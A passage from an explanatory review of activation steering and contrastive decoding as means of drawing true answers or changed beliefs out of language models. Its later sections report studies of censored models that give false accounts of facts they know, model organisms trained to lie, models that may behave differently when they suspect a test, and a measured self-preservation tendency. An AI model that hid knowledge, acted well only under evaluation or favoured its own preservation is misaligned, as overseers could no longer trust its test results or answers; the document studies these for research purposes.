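This is weaker evidence against steering than it looks. Roy and colleagues steered one layer at a time and only at the last position before the answer, whereas ITI shifts dozens of attention heads at every token. Steering only one position may matter less for trivia than for an essay, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from that position. The choice of models matters more. Six of the seven had no training beyond the initial stage of predicting text, and the smallest belong to a generation of models that stored few facts. Steering can't bring out an answer that the weights don't hold, and the experiment didn't test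 whether they held it.

A result of exactly zero is also a little suspicious. Any disturbance strong enough to change a model's answers should correct a few by luck, in cases where the right name was almost as probable as the wrong one. Roy and colleagues don't report how often steering changed the answer at all. If it rarely did, the intervention was too weak to test the idea. It would be more interesting if steering often changed the answer, but only from one wrong answer to another. They acknowledge that the direction may only accompany errors without causing them, or that they may have applied it in the wrong way.

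Simhi and colleagues did check what their models knew, and their results are more useful. Steering corrected a larger share of errors on facts the models knew than on facts they had always got wrong, as one would expect if steering works on stored knowledge. But it still left about four in five errors on known facts uncorrected.

Steering can clearly affect whether a model stands by an answer, even when it doesn't produce a better one. Yang and Jia studied retraction, where a model admits that the answer it just gave is wrong. Models rarely do this, even when they can show in another conversation that they know the answer is wrong. Steering the activations along Yang and Jia's vector towards "correct" made the models stick to their answers. Steering in the opposite direction made them retract more often and made them more likely to go back and check the answer.

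That is good evidence that the model uses the direction, rather than merely containing it in a form a probe can read. The result seems to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use, which many probe results leave open. But the vector contains no information about whether a particular answer should be retracted. If a model has correctly named a politician born in New York City, the same push towards "incorrect" would encourage it to retract a true answer. And a model that retracts a wrong name still has to find a correct one from whatever it can recall when it checks.

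### When the model knows the truth and withholds it

Steering has the best chance of correcting a false answer when a model clearly has the facts but something stops it from stating them. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found such a case in open models from Chinese companies, which train them to avoid or misrepresent certain political subjects. For example, when asked about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, a Qwen3 model from Alibaba usually gives a false account but occasionally a true one, which it could hardly do if it had never learned the facts.

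The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on twelve subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong, and kept the ones that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately. They used ten for tuning and 90 for the test. An uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers extracted more than 1,500 separate facts from its answers, keeping only those that came up at least three times and that another model had verified. For a question about how people commemorate Tiananmen, the facts include candles and the image of Tank Man. Gemini 3 Flash then checked which of these facts a censored model's answer mentioned and which it contradicted.

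Their steering vector had nothing to do with China. They showed the model the same sentence twice, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. The difference of means over 306 such pairs became the vector. They compared it with several other methods:

- An honesty prompt told the larger model never to lie, mislead or withhold information, and told the smaller one to act as a neutral encyclopedia.
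- Few-shot prompting put 16 earlier questions and truthful answers, taken from TruthfulQA, in front of the new question.
- Honesty fine-tuning trained the model on examples of honest behaviour that had no connection with the censored subjects.

For each model, the table gives the average share of facts that an answer mentioned, followed by the share of answers that contradicted at least one fact.

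| Method | Qwen3 32B: facts mentioned | Qwen3 32B: answers with a falsehood | Qwen3 VL 8B: facts mentioned | Qwen3 VL 8B: answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 44.9% | 36.6% | 14.1% | 45.4% |
| Steering | 61.8% | 24.8% | 23.0% | 46.4% |
| Honesty prompt | 57.2% | 35.2% | 17.3% | 36.2% |
| Few-shot prompting | 72.3% | 20.7% | 33.7% | 48.4% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 55.4% | 32.9% | 52.3% | 37.0% |

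On the larger model, steering worked better than the honesty prompt and honesty fine-tuning, but worse than showing the model some truthful answers. It cut the number of answers containing a falsehood by about a third. On the smaller model, steering raised the number of facts mentioned but did not reduce the falsehoods. This is partly because the smaller model refused less often when steered, 10 per cent of the time instead of 18, so it said more of everything. The honesty prompt reduced this model's falsehoods but doubled its refusals to 35 per cent.

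None of the methods eliminated false answers. GPT-4.1 mini, which had supplied the facts, still contradicted one in about 4 per cent of its answers, so zero wasn't quite attainable, but the Qwen models stayed far above 4 per cent with every method. Having the model continue from an opening someone else had written helped in some versions and hurt in others. Few-shot prompting also worked on larger censored models such as DeepSeek R1. The researchers didn't try steering on those because of their size.

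This is elicitation in the strict sense, because neither the vector nor the fine-tuning data mentioned the censored subjects, so the facts that appeared must have come from the weights. When Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3 32B its own answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 81 per cent of the untruthful ones and 8 per cent of the truthful ones, close to GPT-4.1 mini's results. A model that can do this does not believe the official account in the way it believes ordinary facts.

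Pooling ten answers to each question gives an idea of how much the weights held and how much of it steering brought out. A fact counted if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it across the ten answers. Without any intervention, Qwen3 32B scored 69 per cent on this measure, which is more of the facts than a single steered answer mentioned. So on this model, steering partly did in one attempt what repeated questioning could have done in several. With steering, the pooled figure rose to 85 per cent. The smaller model's pooled figure was 27 per cent without intervention, 40 per cent with steering and 73 per cent after honesty fine-tuning, so its weights evidently held a great deal that the vector failed to bring out.

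It is less clear that steering worked by making the model more honest. Casademunt and colleagues also tested versions of the models with the direction associated with refusing harmful requests already removed. On the larger model, removing this direction did almost exactly as well as adding the truthfulness vector, with 61.2 per cent of facts mentioned and 23.4 per cent of answers containing a falsehood. Filling the prompt with ordinary conversation unrelated to truthfulness also helped, as did fine-tuning on general instructions. The censorship seems to be a fairly fragile learned behaviour that many kinds of disturbance can weaken, after which the model reverts to what it learned first. If so, the truthfulness vector may have worked partly just by disturbing the model.

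A later experiment on the same 90 questions strengthens this suspicion, at least for fine-tuning. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training models on either true or false final answers in an unrelated task, guessing facts about an author from a text. If honesty were one general trait, training on true answers should have made the models more open about censored subjects, and training on false answers should have made them less open. Instead, both kinds of training produced the same change in how the models handled those subjects.

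### Models that researchers trained to lie

Methods that work on censorship may not work on other kinds of dishonesty. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, by Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, made a broader comparison, published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in November 2025. It covered 32 model organisms, according to the monthly research review *AI Safety at the Frontier*. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. These had learned to lie or had a reason to lie in their instructions.

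*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary from the DAIR.AI Academy, reports that simple methods did best. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27 to 65 per cent. Like Qwen3, the models were also good at recognising their own lies when asked separately. On Qwen3 32B, however, fine-tuning trailed both steering and few-shot prompting. The order of the methods evidently depends on the model and on how it became dishonest, so neither study supports a general ranking.

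Wang and colleagues also tried steering with a vector built from just one pair of replies. The model had been instructed to deceive in both cases, and it admitted this in one reply and denied it in the other. Casademunt and colleagues report that this vector was effective in the Anthropic tests. They built one the same way for Qwen3, and it worked about as well as the one from 306 pairs. A single pair of replies about deceptive instructions contains no facts about Xinjiang or the other topics in the questions.

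A model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, which complicates all such tests. Cooney, Africa and Irving's *Did you lie?* argues that a study of lying needs models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and that many existing model organisms fail this condition. In an example from their post on the paper, a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or learned the sentence as a reflex. In most of the seven families of models they surveyed, they found only limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

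This makes failures of steering hard to interpret. If a vector can't get such a model to say that the sky is blue, the method may be weak, or the model may no longer believe that it is. The censored Qwen3 models are more informative because they sometimes told the truth without any intervention and could usually recognise their own falsehoods.

### Why one vector cannot hold every answer

The pattern in these results follows from how the method works. ITI and most other forms of steering use the same vector for every question. The researcher computes it from the model's weights $W$ and a set of example statements $S$. If $g$ stands for that computation, and $f$ for the running of the model, the steered answer to a question $q$ is

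$$A = f(q,\,W,\,v), \qquad v = g(W, S).$$

If the examples in $S$ are unrelated to the question, $W$ is the only term on the right-hand side that can contain the answer. So if the model answers correctly more often than chance, the information must already have been in its weights. The vector can change which stored content the model uses, but it can't add the birthplace of a politician who never appeared in the training data.

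This might seem to prove too much. If the vector is the same every time, how can it favour "350" in a question about cakes and "Canberra" in one about Australia? The answer depends on where the researcher adds it. At the last layer it really can't do this. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the logits there are $z = Ux$, where $U$ is the unembedding matrix, and adding the vector gives

$$z' = U(x + \alpha v) = z + \alpha\,Uv.$$

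The change $\alpha Uv$ is the same for every question, so a vector that raises "350" by 3 points relative to "450" on a question about cakes will do the same on a question about how many grams of flour to use. Consistent with this, Roy and colleagues corrected no false answers when they steered at the last layer.

A vector added at an earlier layer passes through the rest of the network. For a small push, the change in the logits is approximately $\alpha J(x)v$, where the matrix $J(x)$ gives the sensitivity of the final logits to changes at that layer for prompt $x$. The effect differs between questions only because $J(x)$ does, and $J(x)$ is determined by the prompt and the weights. If training has connected the direction for "true" with the retrieval of whatever the model has stored about the subject, the same vector can help with questions about both cakes and capitals. Like an instruction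 to be accurate, the vector contains no answers and leaves the model to find them.

A vector with 4,096 numbers has plenty of room for facts, but the facts it holds depend on how it was made. Someone who already knew the right oven temperature could train a vector that makes a model say "350" whenever cakes come up. A vector averaged over statements about whales and capitals is made from data that doesn't include that temperature. Steering did correct some answers that Simhi and colleagues' models had always got wrong, but the models may have stored some of those facts, and any push will sometimes produce the right answer by accident.

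### Vectors made for a single question

If the limit comes from where the vector gets its information, a vector built from the correct answer should be able to exceed it. In *Fusion Steering*, Chang and Yasin (2025) built such a vector for each of 260 short factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset that Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, had answered wrongly. They prompted the model with each question, its correct answer and an explanation, and averaged the model's activations over the tokens of the answer and explanation. They then asked the question alone and pushed the activations at every layer towards that average.

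In their notation, $h_l$ is the recorded average at layer $l$ and $\mu_l$ is the average activation while the model handles the plain question. The method first shifts each activation by $\gamma(h_l - \mu_l)$ and then mixes the shifted version with the original in the proportion $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$. Put together, the two steps amount to

$$a' = a + \alpha\gamma\,(h_l - \mu_l),$$

so the two settings matter only through their product. Structurally this is ordinary steering. The novelty is that $h_l$ comes from a text containing the answer.

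The model gave fully correct answers to 24 of the 260 questions with one steering strength for the whole network, and to 34 (13.1 per cent) with separate strengths for the early, middle and late layers. On a question whose correct answer was "Harvard University", the unsteered model said the University of London, the model steered with a single strength said MIT, and the model steered with separate strengths said Harvard. Steering also broke some replies completely, and more replies received the lowest quality grade than without steering.

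Chang and Yasin used the correct answer a second time to choose the steering strengths. For each question, they tried five settings and kept the one with the best score, which depended mainly on how many words the reply shared with the correct answer. This inflates the result, because picking the best of five attempts using the correct answer will make a model look better than giving it one attempt. No one could use the method without already knowing the answer, and anyone who knew it could put it in the prompt instead.

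So these corrections install the answer for only one run, and they don't count against the argument about fixed vectors. The installation also worked surprisingly poorly. The vector came from a text that contained the answer, and the researchers tuned it against the answer, but the model still failed on 87 per cent of the questions. Averaging is probably part of the reason. It blends the tokens of the answer with those of a much longer explanation and discards their order, so it conveys a fact much less precisely than the text itself. The vector may convey the general topics of universities and art but not the name of one university.

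A question-specific vector need not contain the answer, though. A method could read the model's activations for each question, find the candidate answer that a probe ranks highest, and steer towards it. This would still count as elicitation because it would draw only on the weights, and it would be limited by what a probe can find there. Going by Gekhman and colleagues' results, it would correct some errors on obscure questions, but for many of them the weights probably don't contain the answer.

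Entrenched false beliefs are a different problem, because the weights do hold an answer, but a wrong one. If further training has led a model to represent "Cakes bake at 450°F" the way it represents ordinary truths, steering it along the truth direction should make it more inclined to say 450. Steering the other way might make it doubt the figure, as Yang and Jia's models doubted their answers, but it would also make the model doubt everything else it was about to say. None of the experiments described here tried to correct such a belief by steering. Steering would be easier for a belief that should be the same whatever the question, such as whether the conversation is a test, because one fixed vector could in principle encode it fully.

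## Can steering change what a model takes its situation to be?

Some of a model's beliefs come from the conversation rather than from training. The model infers from the prompt who is speaking, what the user wants and whether the exchange looks like a test. These beliefs exist only in its activations, and the model forms them again in every conversation.

A model's beliefs about its situation should be easier to steer than stored facts, because one vector can suit every question in the conversation. The vector also needs to carry very little information, because the choice is usually between a few possibilities that the model already represents. Its training text contained plenty of exams and ordinary conversations, for example.

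The text that gave rise to the belief stays in the prompt during steering, and the model can attend to it again at every new token. Steering therefore has to outweigh that evidence throughout generation.

### Steering as a change of prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to describe how prompting and steering affect a model's beliefs. The paper treats a model as having some degree of belief in a concept, for example that it is playing a narcissist. In log odds, the model's belief after reading the prompt is its prior belief plus the evidence in the prompt, and steering changes the prior.

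Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 99, a probability of 1 per cent, so the natural log odds are about −4.6. Steering that adds 3 raises the log odds to −1.6, a probability of about 17 per cent. If the conversation also contains evidence that adds 2, the log odds rise to 0.4 and the probability to about 60 per cent. Without steering, the same evidence would have raised the probability to only about 7 per cent.

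The full formula is

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $c$ is the concept, $x$ the prompt, $b$ the log prior odds, $m$ the steering strength and $N$ the number of examples in the prompt that fit the concept. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ set how much steering and examples count, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less than the one before. If $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ were both 0.5, the evidence worth 2 would take 16 examples, because $0.5 \times \sqrt{16} = 2$. With the same values, the model would reach even odds after about 85 examples without steering and after about 10 with it. A moderate push can therefore make a model's behaviour tip over much earlier in a conversation.

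The steering term follows from the assumption that models represent concepts linearly. If the log odds are a linear function of the activations, $w \cdot h + k$, then adding $m d$ to $h$ raises the log odds by $m(w \cdot d)$ for any prompt. Bigelow and colleagues call this a change of prior because the term stays the same as the number of examples increases, while the evidence grows.

The researchers tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and it had to answer yes or no. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted the persona, and they steered the model towards or away from the persona at various strengths. They fitted the four constants on some strengths and predicted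 the model's answers at others. The predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at r = 0.98, averaged over the five personas.

That figure is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the curves are smooth and S-shaped and most of the held-out strengths presumably lay between strengths used for fitting. The formula also breaks down when steering is very strong, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Still, it was not obvious in advance that the effects of examples and steering would simply add together.

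A bigger reservation is that the formula equates the model's belief in a persona with the probability that it gives the persona's answer. A model that had merely become more likely to answer like a narcissist, without taking itself to be one in any other respect, would produce the same curves. A general push towards "yes" can't explain the results, though, because "no" was the fitting answer for half of the statements. The experiments covered personas and, in one further task, swapped sentiment labels for financial news, but not facts. Bigelow and colleagues note that steering could not change a model's belief in a concept it doesn't represent. That would apply to a model that had never learned the fact in question.

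### Does the model reason from the new belief?

One way to tell whether steering has changed a model's belief or only its answer is to check whether the model's later calculations shift to match. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, applied this test to 7-billion-parameter models that they had trained to track a changing state. The model read a series of moves and wrote down the state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves.

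The researchers edited the activations at one written state to reverse the bit internally, leaving the text unchanged. The model's next step matched the result of applying the next move to the edited state 80 per cent of the time in one version of the task and 91 per cent in the other. Random edits of the same kind produced a match about 2 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, so the edit had not just planted a particular answer.

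Ordinary steering, by contrast, can produce the right output by a route quite unlike the one the model normally takes. Shih and colleagues also steered Qwen and Llama models with function vectors, which are averages of what certain attention heads produce while a model does a task correctly. The vectors made the models put verbs into the past tense or translate English into Spanish. But they were 77 and 26 times as large as the difference the task itself normally makes to the activations at that layer, and they had almost no effect when scaled down to that size. The comparison covered only one layer and one position, and the normal route may involve several of each.

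In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) steered beliefs whose correct values they could calculate. They gave models 20,000 letters produced by an artificial process with hidden states. For example, a machine might print F with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.3 in state B. Someone who thinks the two states equally likely and then sees an F should give state A a probability of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent, before allowing for the machine's next change of state. Predicting the next letter as well as possible requires updating this belief with each letter.

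Linear probes could read the correct belief from the activations of all six models tested, accounting for 83 to 99 per cent of its variation at the best layer. The researchers then fitted a linear map $E$ from beliefs to activations and used it to replace the current belief $\eta$ with a target belief $\eta^*$:

$$h' = h + E(\eta^*) - E(\eta).$$

Injecting the target belief at the last ten positions moved Qwen3.5-9B's predictions towards those that belief implied and away from those the actual letters implied. Injecting a random belief did not bring the predictions closer to the target's. The method worked best in the last third of the layers. When the researchers steered at early layers, later layers often restored the original belief, presumably because those layers could still access the letters through attention.

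This is the most direct evidence that steering can change a belief formed in context, but the probabilities of the next letter are a linear function of the belief, so changing one changes the other. Balcells and colleagues found that they could also alter the part of the belief that doesn't affect the next letter, and that the change appeared in later layers. Unlike Shih and colleagues, they could not establish whether the change affected predictions further ahead. Their method also requires a different vector at each position and knowledge of the correct belief, which nobody has for an ordinary conversation.

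Steering had a weaker effect in a more everyday task. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights and learn over five rounds how much a user cares about features such as price and duration. They could only partly inject a chosen belief about the user's preferences into a model trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant, and no single token or layer carried the effect. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, found that an intervention at run time can also replace a reasoning model's belief about what it has been asked.

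### When steering does not set the action

A belief about the situation matters mostly because of what the model does with it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, move through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before the model began to reason, probes could be used to determine whether it had the key with 100 per cent accuracy, and to locate the model within one cell of its true position 95.5 per cent of the time. The model still made poor moves. In three cases the researchers describe, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

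One experiment tested whether steering the activations over the last dozen or so tokens of a model's reasoning could control its next move. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from another decision worked in 20.8 per cent of cases at the best layer.

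This result is evidence that being able to read something at one place in the network doesn't make that place a good one for controlling the action. It doesn't prove that a readable belief can't be used to steer, because the researchers could read how settled the model was on a move at those tokens, not where it took itself to be. They also didn't test whether changing the model's belief about its location would change how it moved.

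Editing the text worked far better. The researchers appended a sentence to the model's unfinished reasoning, stating that its second choice of move was the correct one. The model always switched when it had given its first choice a probability below 70 per cent, and switched 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was at least 95 per cent. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6 per cent of cases. The model had typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning, so by the last dozen tokens the context contained a long argument for that move. In Bayesian terms, the steering may have come after most of the evidence was already in the context.

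### Steering awareness of tests

The situational belief that matters most to developers is whether a conversation is a test, because if a model behaves well only in tests, its test results don't show how it will behave in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge the alignment of one leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. If a steering vector could make a model mistake a test for ordinary use, evaluators could see how it would behave outside the test.

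Heidari and colleagues built such a vector for several open models from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluator. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for signs that the steered model thought it was in a test. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points in three of the four models they steered. In the fourth, Qwen3-32B, the effect was irregular and many answers were empty.

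Steering in the opposite direction, which is what an evaluator would want, did not reliably lower the score. The models hardly ever mentioned tests even without steering, and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's unsteered answers scored 0, so the score had almost no room to fall. Yet a probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, so we can't tell from the scores whether steering removed a belief that the models did not express. The increase is ambiguous too, since a vector associated with evaluation might make a model write about tests without changing what it takes its situation to be.

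Behaviour is a better guide, if we know how the belief should affect it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) steered models along a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. This changed the models' behaviour on three other tasks, while steering with random vectors did not, which is evidence that the direction itself affects behaviour. But they also gave 35 models harmful requests and found that opposite descriptions of the situation had similar effects. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, 12.2 per cent when told that the situation was real and 13.2 per cent when told that a grader would assess the answer. We therefore can't tell from a fall in compliance which of the two a model believes.

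The direction might also track what a test looks like. Gemma 2 9B distinguished transcripts of tests from real conversations with an AUROC of 0.676, but its AUROC fell to 0.508, about chance, on prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose. Probes were much less affected when Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts, so the activations may contain a more reliable signal than the models' answers suggest.

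*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how hard the behavioural results can be to interpret. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 33.2 per cent on a measure of self-preservation without steering. If the model had been hiding such a tendency because it suspected a test, suppressing the suspicion should have raised the score. Instead, the score fell with steering in both directions, to 22.4 per cent in one and 27.0 per cent in the other. If the suspicion was driving the behaviour, steering in opposite directions should have had opposite effects. The model's answers varied a lot, and perhaps steering in either direction disturbed it.

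Telling a model about its situation may work better than steering it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a certain marker more often when its instructions present the conversation as an evaluation. A line in the system prompt saying that the conversation was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero on every dataset, and no steering vector did as well. Saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can evaluate a deployed model too. Steering might still have an advantage with a model that distrusts such statements, since it adds no statement for the model to doubt, but this experiment didn't test that.

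### Returning to the task under steering

A model sometimes resists steering partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain ordinary things, such as how to organise a closet, while steering every token towards an unrelated topic. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions, it began with standing, sitting and lying down. Then, with the steering still on, it said it had made a mistake and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to the law of refraction.

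Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted and gave a better answer in only 3.8 per cent of its replies, and four smaller models did so in less than 1 per cent. The same models never restarted in 7,892 replies without steering. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track if it went off-topic raised its rate to 14.8 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues counted only open restarts, so models may have returned to the subject more often without announcing it.

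The model doesn't need to detect the vector to correct itself, because the question is still in the prompt and an answer about body positions plainly doesn't fit it. To check this, the researchers gave the beginnings of steered answers to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent under steering, and about 95 per cent of its restarts led to a better answer, compared with about half under steering. Reading the off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger the correction, and the vector made the correction harder.

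The cause of the recovery after a restart is less clear. McKenzie and colleagues compared the text that followed successful restarts with steered text that continued from an equally long on-topic passage. The text after restarts scored 54.5 for relevance and the comparison text 30.4, against 8.7 with no such passage. They conclude that recent on-topic words explain only about half of the recovery. But they had selected restarts that led to better answers, which biases the comparison in favour of restarts. They also found 26 internal features that seem to contribute, since switching them off reduced successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent of replies.

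### What remains after steering stops

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so a new conversation without the vector starts from the same prior as before. Within the same conversation, steering can leave traces in the text the model has written and in the attention cache, which stores vectors from earlier positions to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The cached vectors were computed from steered activations, so they might still affect later tokens after steering stops.

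*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) measured the cache's effect separately from the text's. Its method steers a small reasoning model at paragraph breaks so that it spends less time rechecking its work. Vitenko took 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) and ran the same text through the model with and without the vector. The vector raised the probability of the token right after a steered break by a median factor of 793. Everywhere else, where it could act only through the cache, the median factor was 1.00, and 99.1 per cent of tokens had a factor between 0.8 and 1.2.

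The cache therefore carried almost none of the effect forward, at least when only about 1 per cent of tokens came directly after a push. Steering every token may have a more lasting effect, and Vitenko cites work in which it made a model incoherent after a few turns. A change to the cache can also be designed to have a lasting effect. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a single edit to the cached vectors, made after the model has read the prompt, that keeps influencing later tokens without further steering.

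Most ordinary steering seems to work only while the vector stays in place, even within a single pass through the network. When Shih and colleagues added a function vector at one layer and subtracted it a few layers later, its specific effect on the task disappeared. Their edit to the written state lasted longer. In one version of the task, the model followed the edited state about 86 per cent of the time at each of the next three steps, and by then it was also writing down states that agreed with the edit.

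Text written under steering can continue to affect a model after the steering vector is removed. When McKenzie and colleagues removed the vector but kept the off-topic opening, the model openly restarted in at most 13.5 per cent of cases. In the Bayesian account, words written under steering become evidence once they are in the context. In the earlier example, a prior of −4.6 and evidence worth 2 give log odds of −2.6, or a probability of 7 per cent, without any steering. If the model's own steered replies add another 1.5, the log odds after the vector is removed are −1.1, or a probability of 25 per cent.

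Deleting those replies from the conversation and recomputing the cache would return the model to 7 per cent. Copying the replies into another conversation would influence the model there too, even without a steering vector. The replies can change the weights only if someone trains a model on them, as Vitenko did with steered reasoning.

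## Can contrastive decoding recover a truth the model would not have said?

Contrastive decoding compares two predictions for the next token and favours tokens that the better prediction rates more highly than the other does. It can bring out a true answer that a model has stored but ranks second. It can also strengthen a false one, because the calculation doesn't depend on which answer is true.

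### Subtracting a weaker prediction

The method starts by dropping every token that the stronger prediction finds implausible. It keeps the set

$$V = \{x : p_{\text{strong}}(x) \ge \beta \max_w p_{\text{strong}}(w)\},$$

where $\beta$ is usually 0.1, so a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability. It then scores the tokens that remain:

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{strong}}(x) - \log p_{\text{weak}}(x).$$

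The program either picks the token with the highest score or converts the scores to probabilities with softmax and samples a token. Some later versions take the stronger prediction and add a multiple of its difference from the weaker one, instead of using the difference alone.

*Contrastive Decoding* (2022) introduced the rule to make text more fluent and coherent, not more accurate. It took the stronger prediction from a large model and the weaker one from a small model, which is more likely to repeat itself.

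The cutoff is essential because, without it, a token with a probability of 0.001 in the stronger prediction and 0.00001 in the weaker one would score log 100, or 4.6, and outscore almost any sensible word. In one experiment, removing the cutoff lowered a measure of coherence from 0.69 to 0.23 and turned the output into gibberish.

The cutoff also limits what the method can correct. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a top token with a probability above 10/11, or about 91 per cent, is the only token left after the cutoff, because all the others together have less than a tenth of its probability. The method then keeps that token even if it is wrong.

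### What to contrast

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) takes both predictions from a single model. It gets the weaker prediction by applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, and uses the model's final output as the stronger one. At each step, DoLa chooses the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one.

The idea came from watching LLaMA 7B answer a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. Its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" kept changing into the last few layers, while its predictions for words such as "was" and "the" settled by the middle of the network. Chuang and colleagues inferred that the late layers add factual knowledge, which the subtraction should amplify.

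Later researchers weakened the second prediction in other ways. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ran the same model but skipped a few layers. *DHI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to be misinformed, using 9,196 questions with correct answers and penalising it only for producing the words that carried the answer. Context-aware decoding, which *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced, compares a model's predictions with and without a document in the prompt.

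| Stronger prediction | Weaker prediction | Possible source of new information |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | Small model | The small model's weights |
| Final layer | Earlier layer | None |
| Full model | Same model with layers skipped | None |
| Ordinary model | Deliberately misinformed model | The second model's training |
| Model with a document | Same model without it | The document |

### Olympia and the oven

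Chuang and colleagues illustrate DoLa with the capital of Washington state, which is Olympia, though Seattle is much better known. The probabilities below for this example and those for a model that has learned the false baking temperature are invented.

| Question | Token | Early layer | Final layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Washington | Seattle | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Capital of Washington | Olympia | 0.08 | 0.35 | 1.48 |
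| Oven temperature for a cake | 450°F | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.70 |
| Oven temperature for a cake | 350°F | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Without the contrast, the most probable answer to the first question is "Seattle". But the probability of "Seattle" hardly rises between the two layers, while that of "Olympia" more than quadruples, so the contrast ranks "Olympia" first. If only these two tokens pass the cutoff, the softmax gives "Olympia" a probability of 80 per cent.

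In the cake example, the late layers favour the falsehood. The final layer puts 65 per cent of the two temperatures' combined probability on 450°F, and contrastive decoding raises this to 82 per cent, making the model more confident in its error.

DoLa's effect depends on which answer the late layers add. If a false belief appeared in the early layers and the truth only later, as with Seattle and Olympia, DoLa would help. None of the experiments discussed here measured where in the network a planted falsehood such as 450°F appears, so the cake example shows only what could happen. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation a model acquired in training.

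### Where new information can come from

When both predictions come from the same weights and the same prompt, contrastive decoding only reweights what the model already predicts. The correct token must pass the cutoff before it can be reweighted. Gekhman and colleagues found questions where a probe ranked the right answer first although the model gave it a probability below 1 per cent. The cutoff would usually remove such an answer, unless the model spread its probability thinly over many wrong ones.

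A misinformed second model could in principle bring in new facts, but it mostly seems to help by using information already in its weights. Guo and colleagues' training data did not come from the benchmark they tested on. To help with a new question, their misinformed model has to give the right answer an unusually low probability, and it can do that selectively only if its weights contain some information about which answer is right. The method should therefore fail on an entrenched false belief. If a model believes 450°F is correct and then learns to avoid the truth, it would presumably avoid 450°F, and subtracting its prediction would make 450°F more likely.

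A document can supply a missing fact. Suppose a model gives 450°F a probability of 0.55 and 350°F a probability of 0.30, and a cookbook page changes these to 0.45 and 0.40. The model would still most likely answer 450°F. But the page has raised the probability of 350°F by a third and lowered that of 450°F by nearly a fifth, so their log-ratio scores are 0.29 and −0.20, and contrastive decoding picks 350°F. The page supplies the fact only for that run, and a page with a false temperature would work just as well.

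Shi and colleagues found that context-aware decoding was especially effective when the document contradicted what the model had learned. It also made summaries more faithful to their source, improving LLaMA's results on factuality measures by 14.3 per cent. *CoCoA* (2025) points out that applying the method at the same strength to every question corrects too much when the document and the model already agree, and too little when they conflict only subtly.

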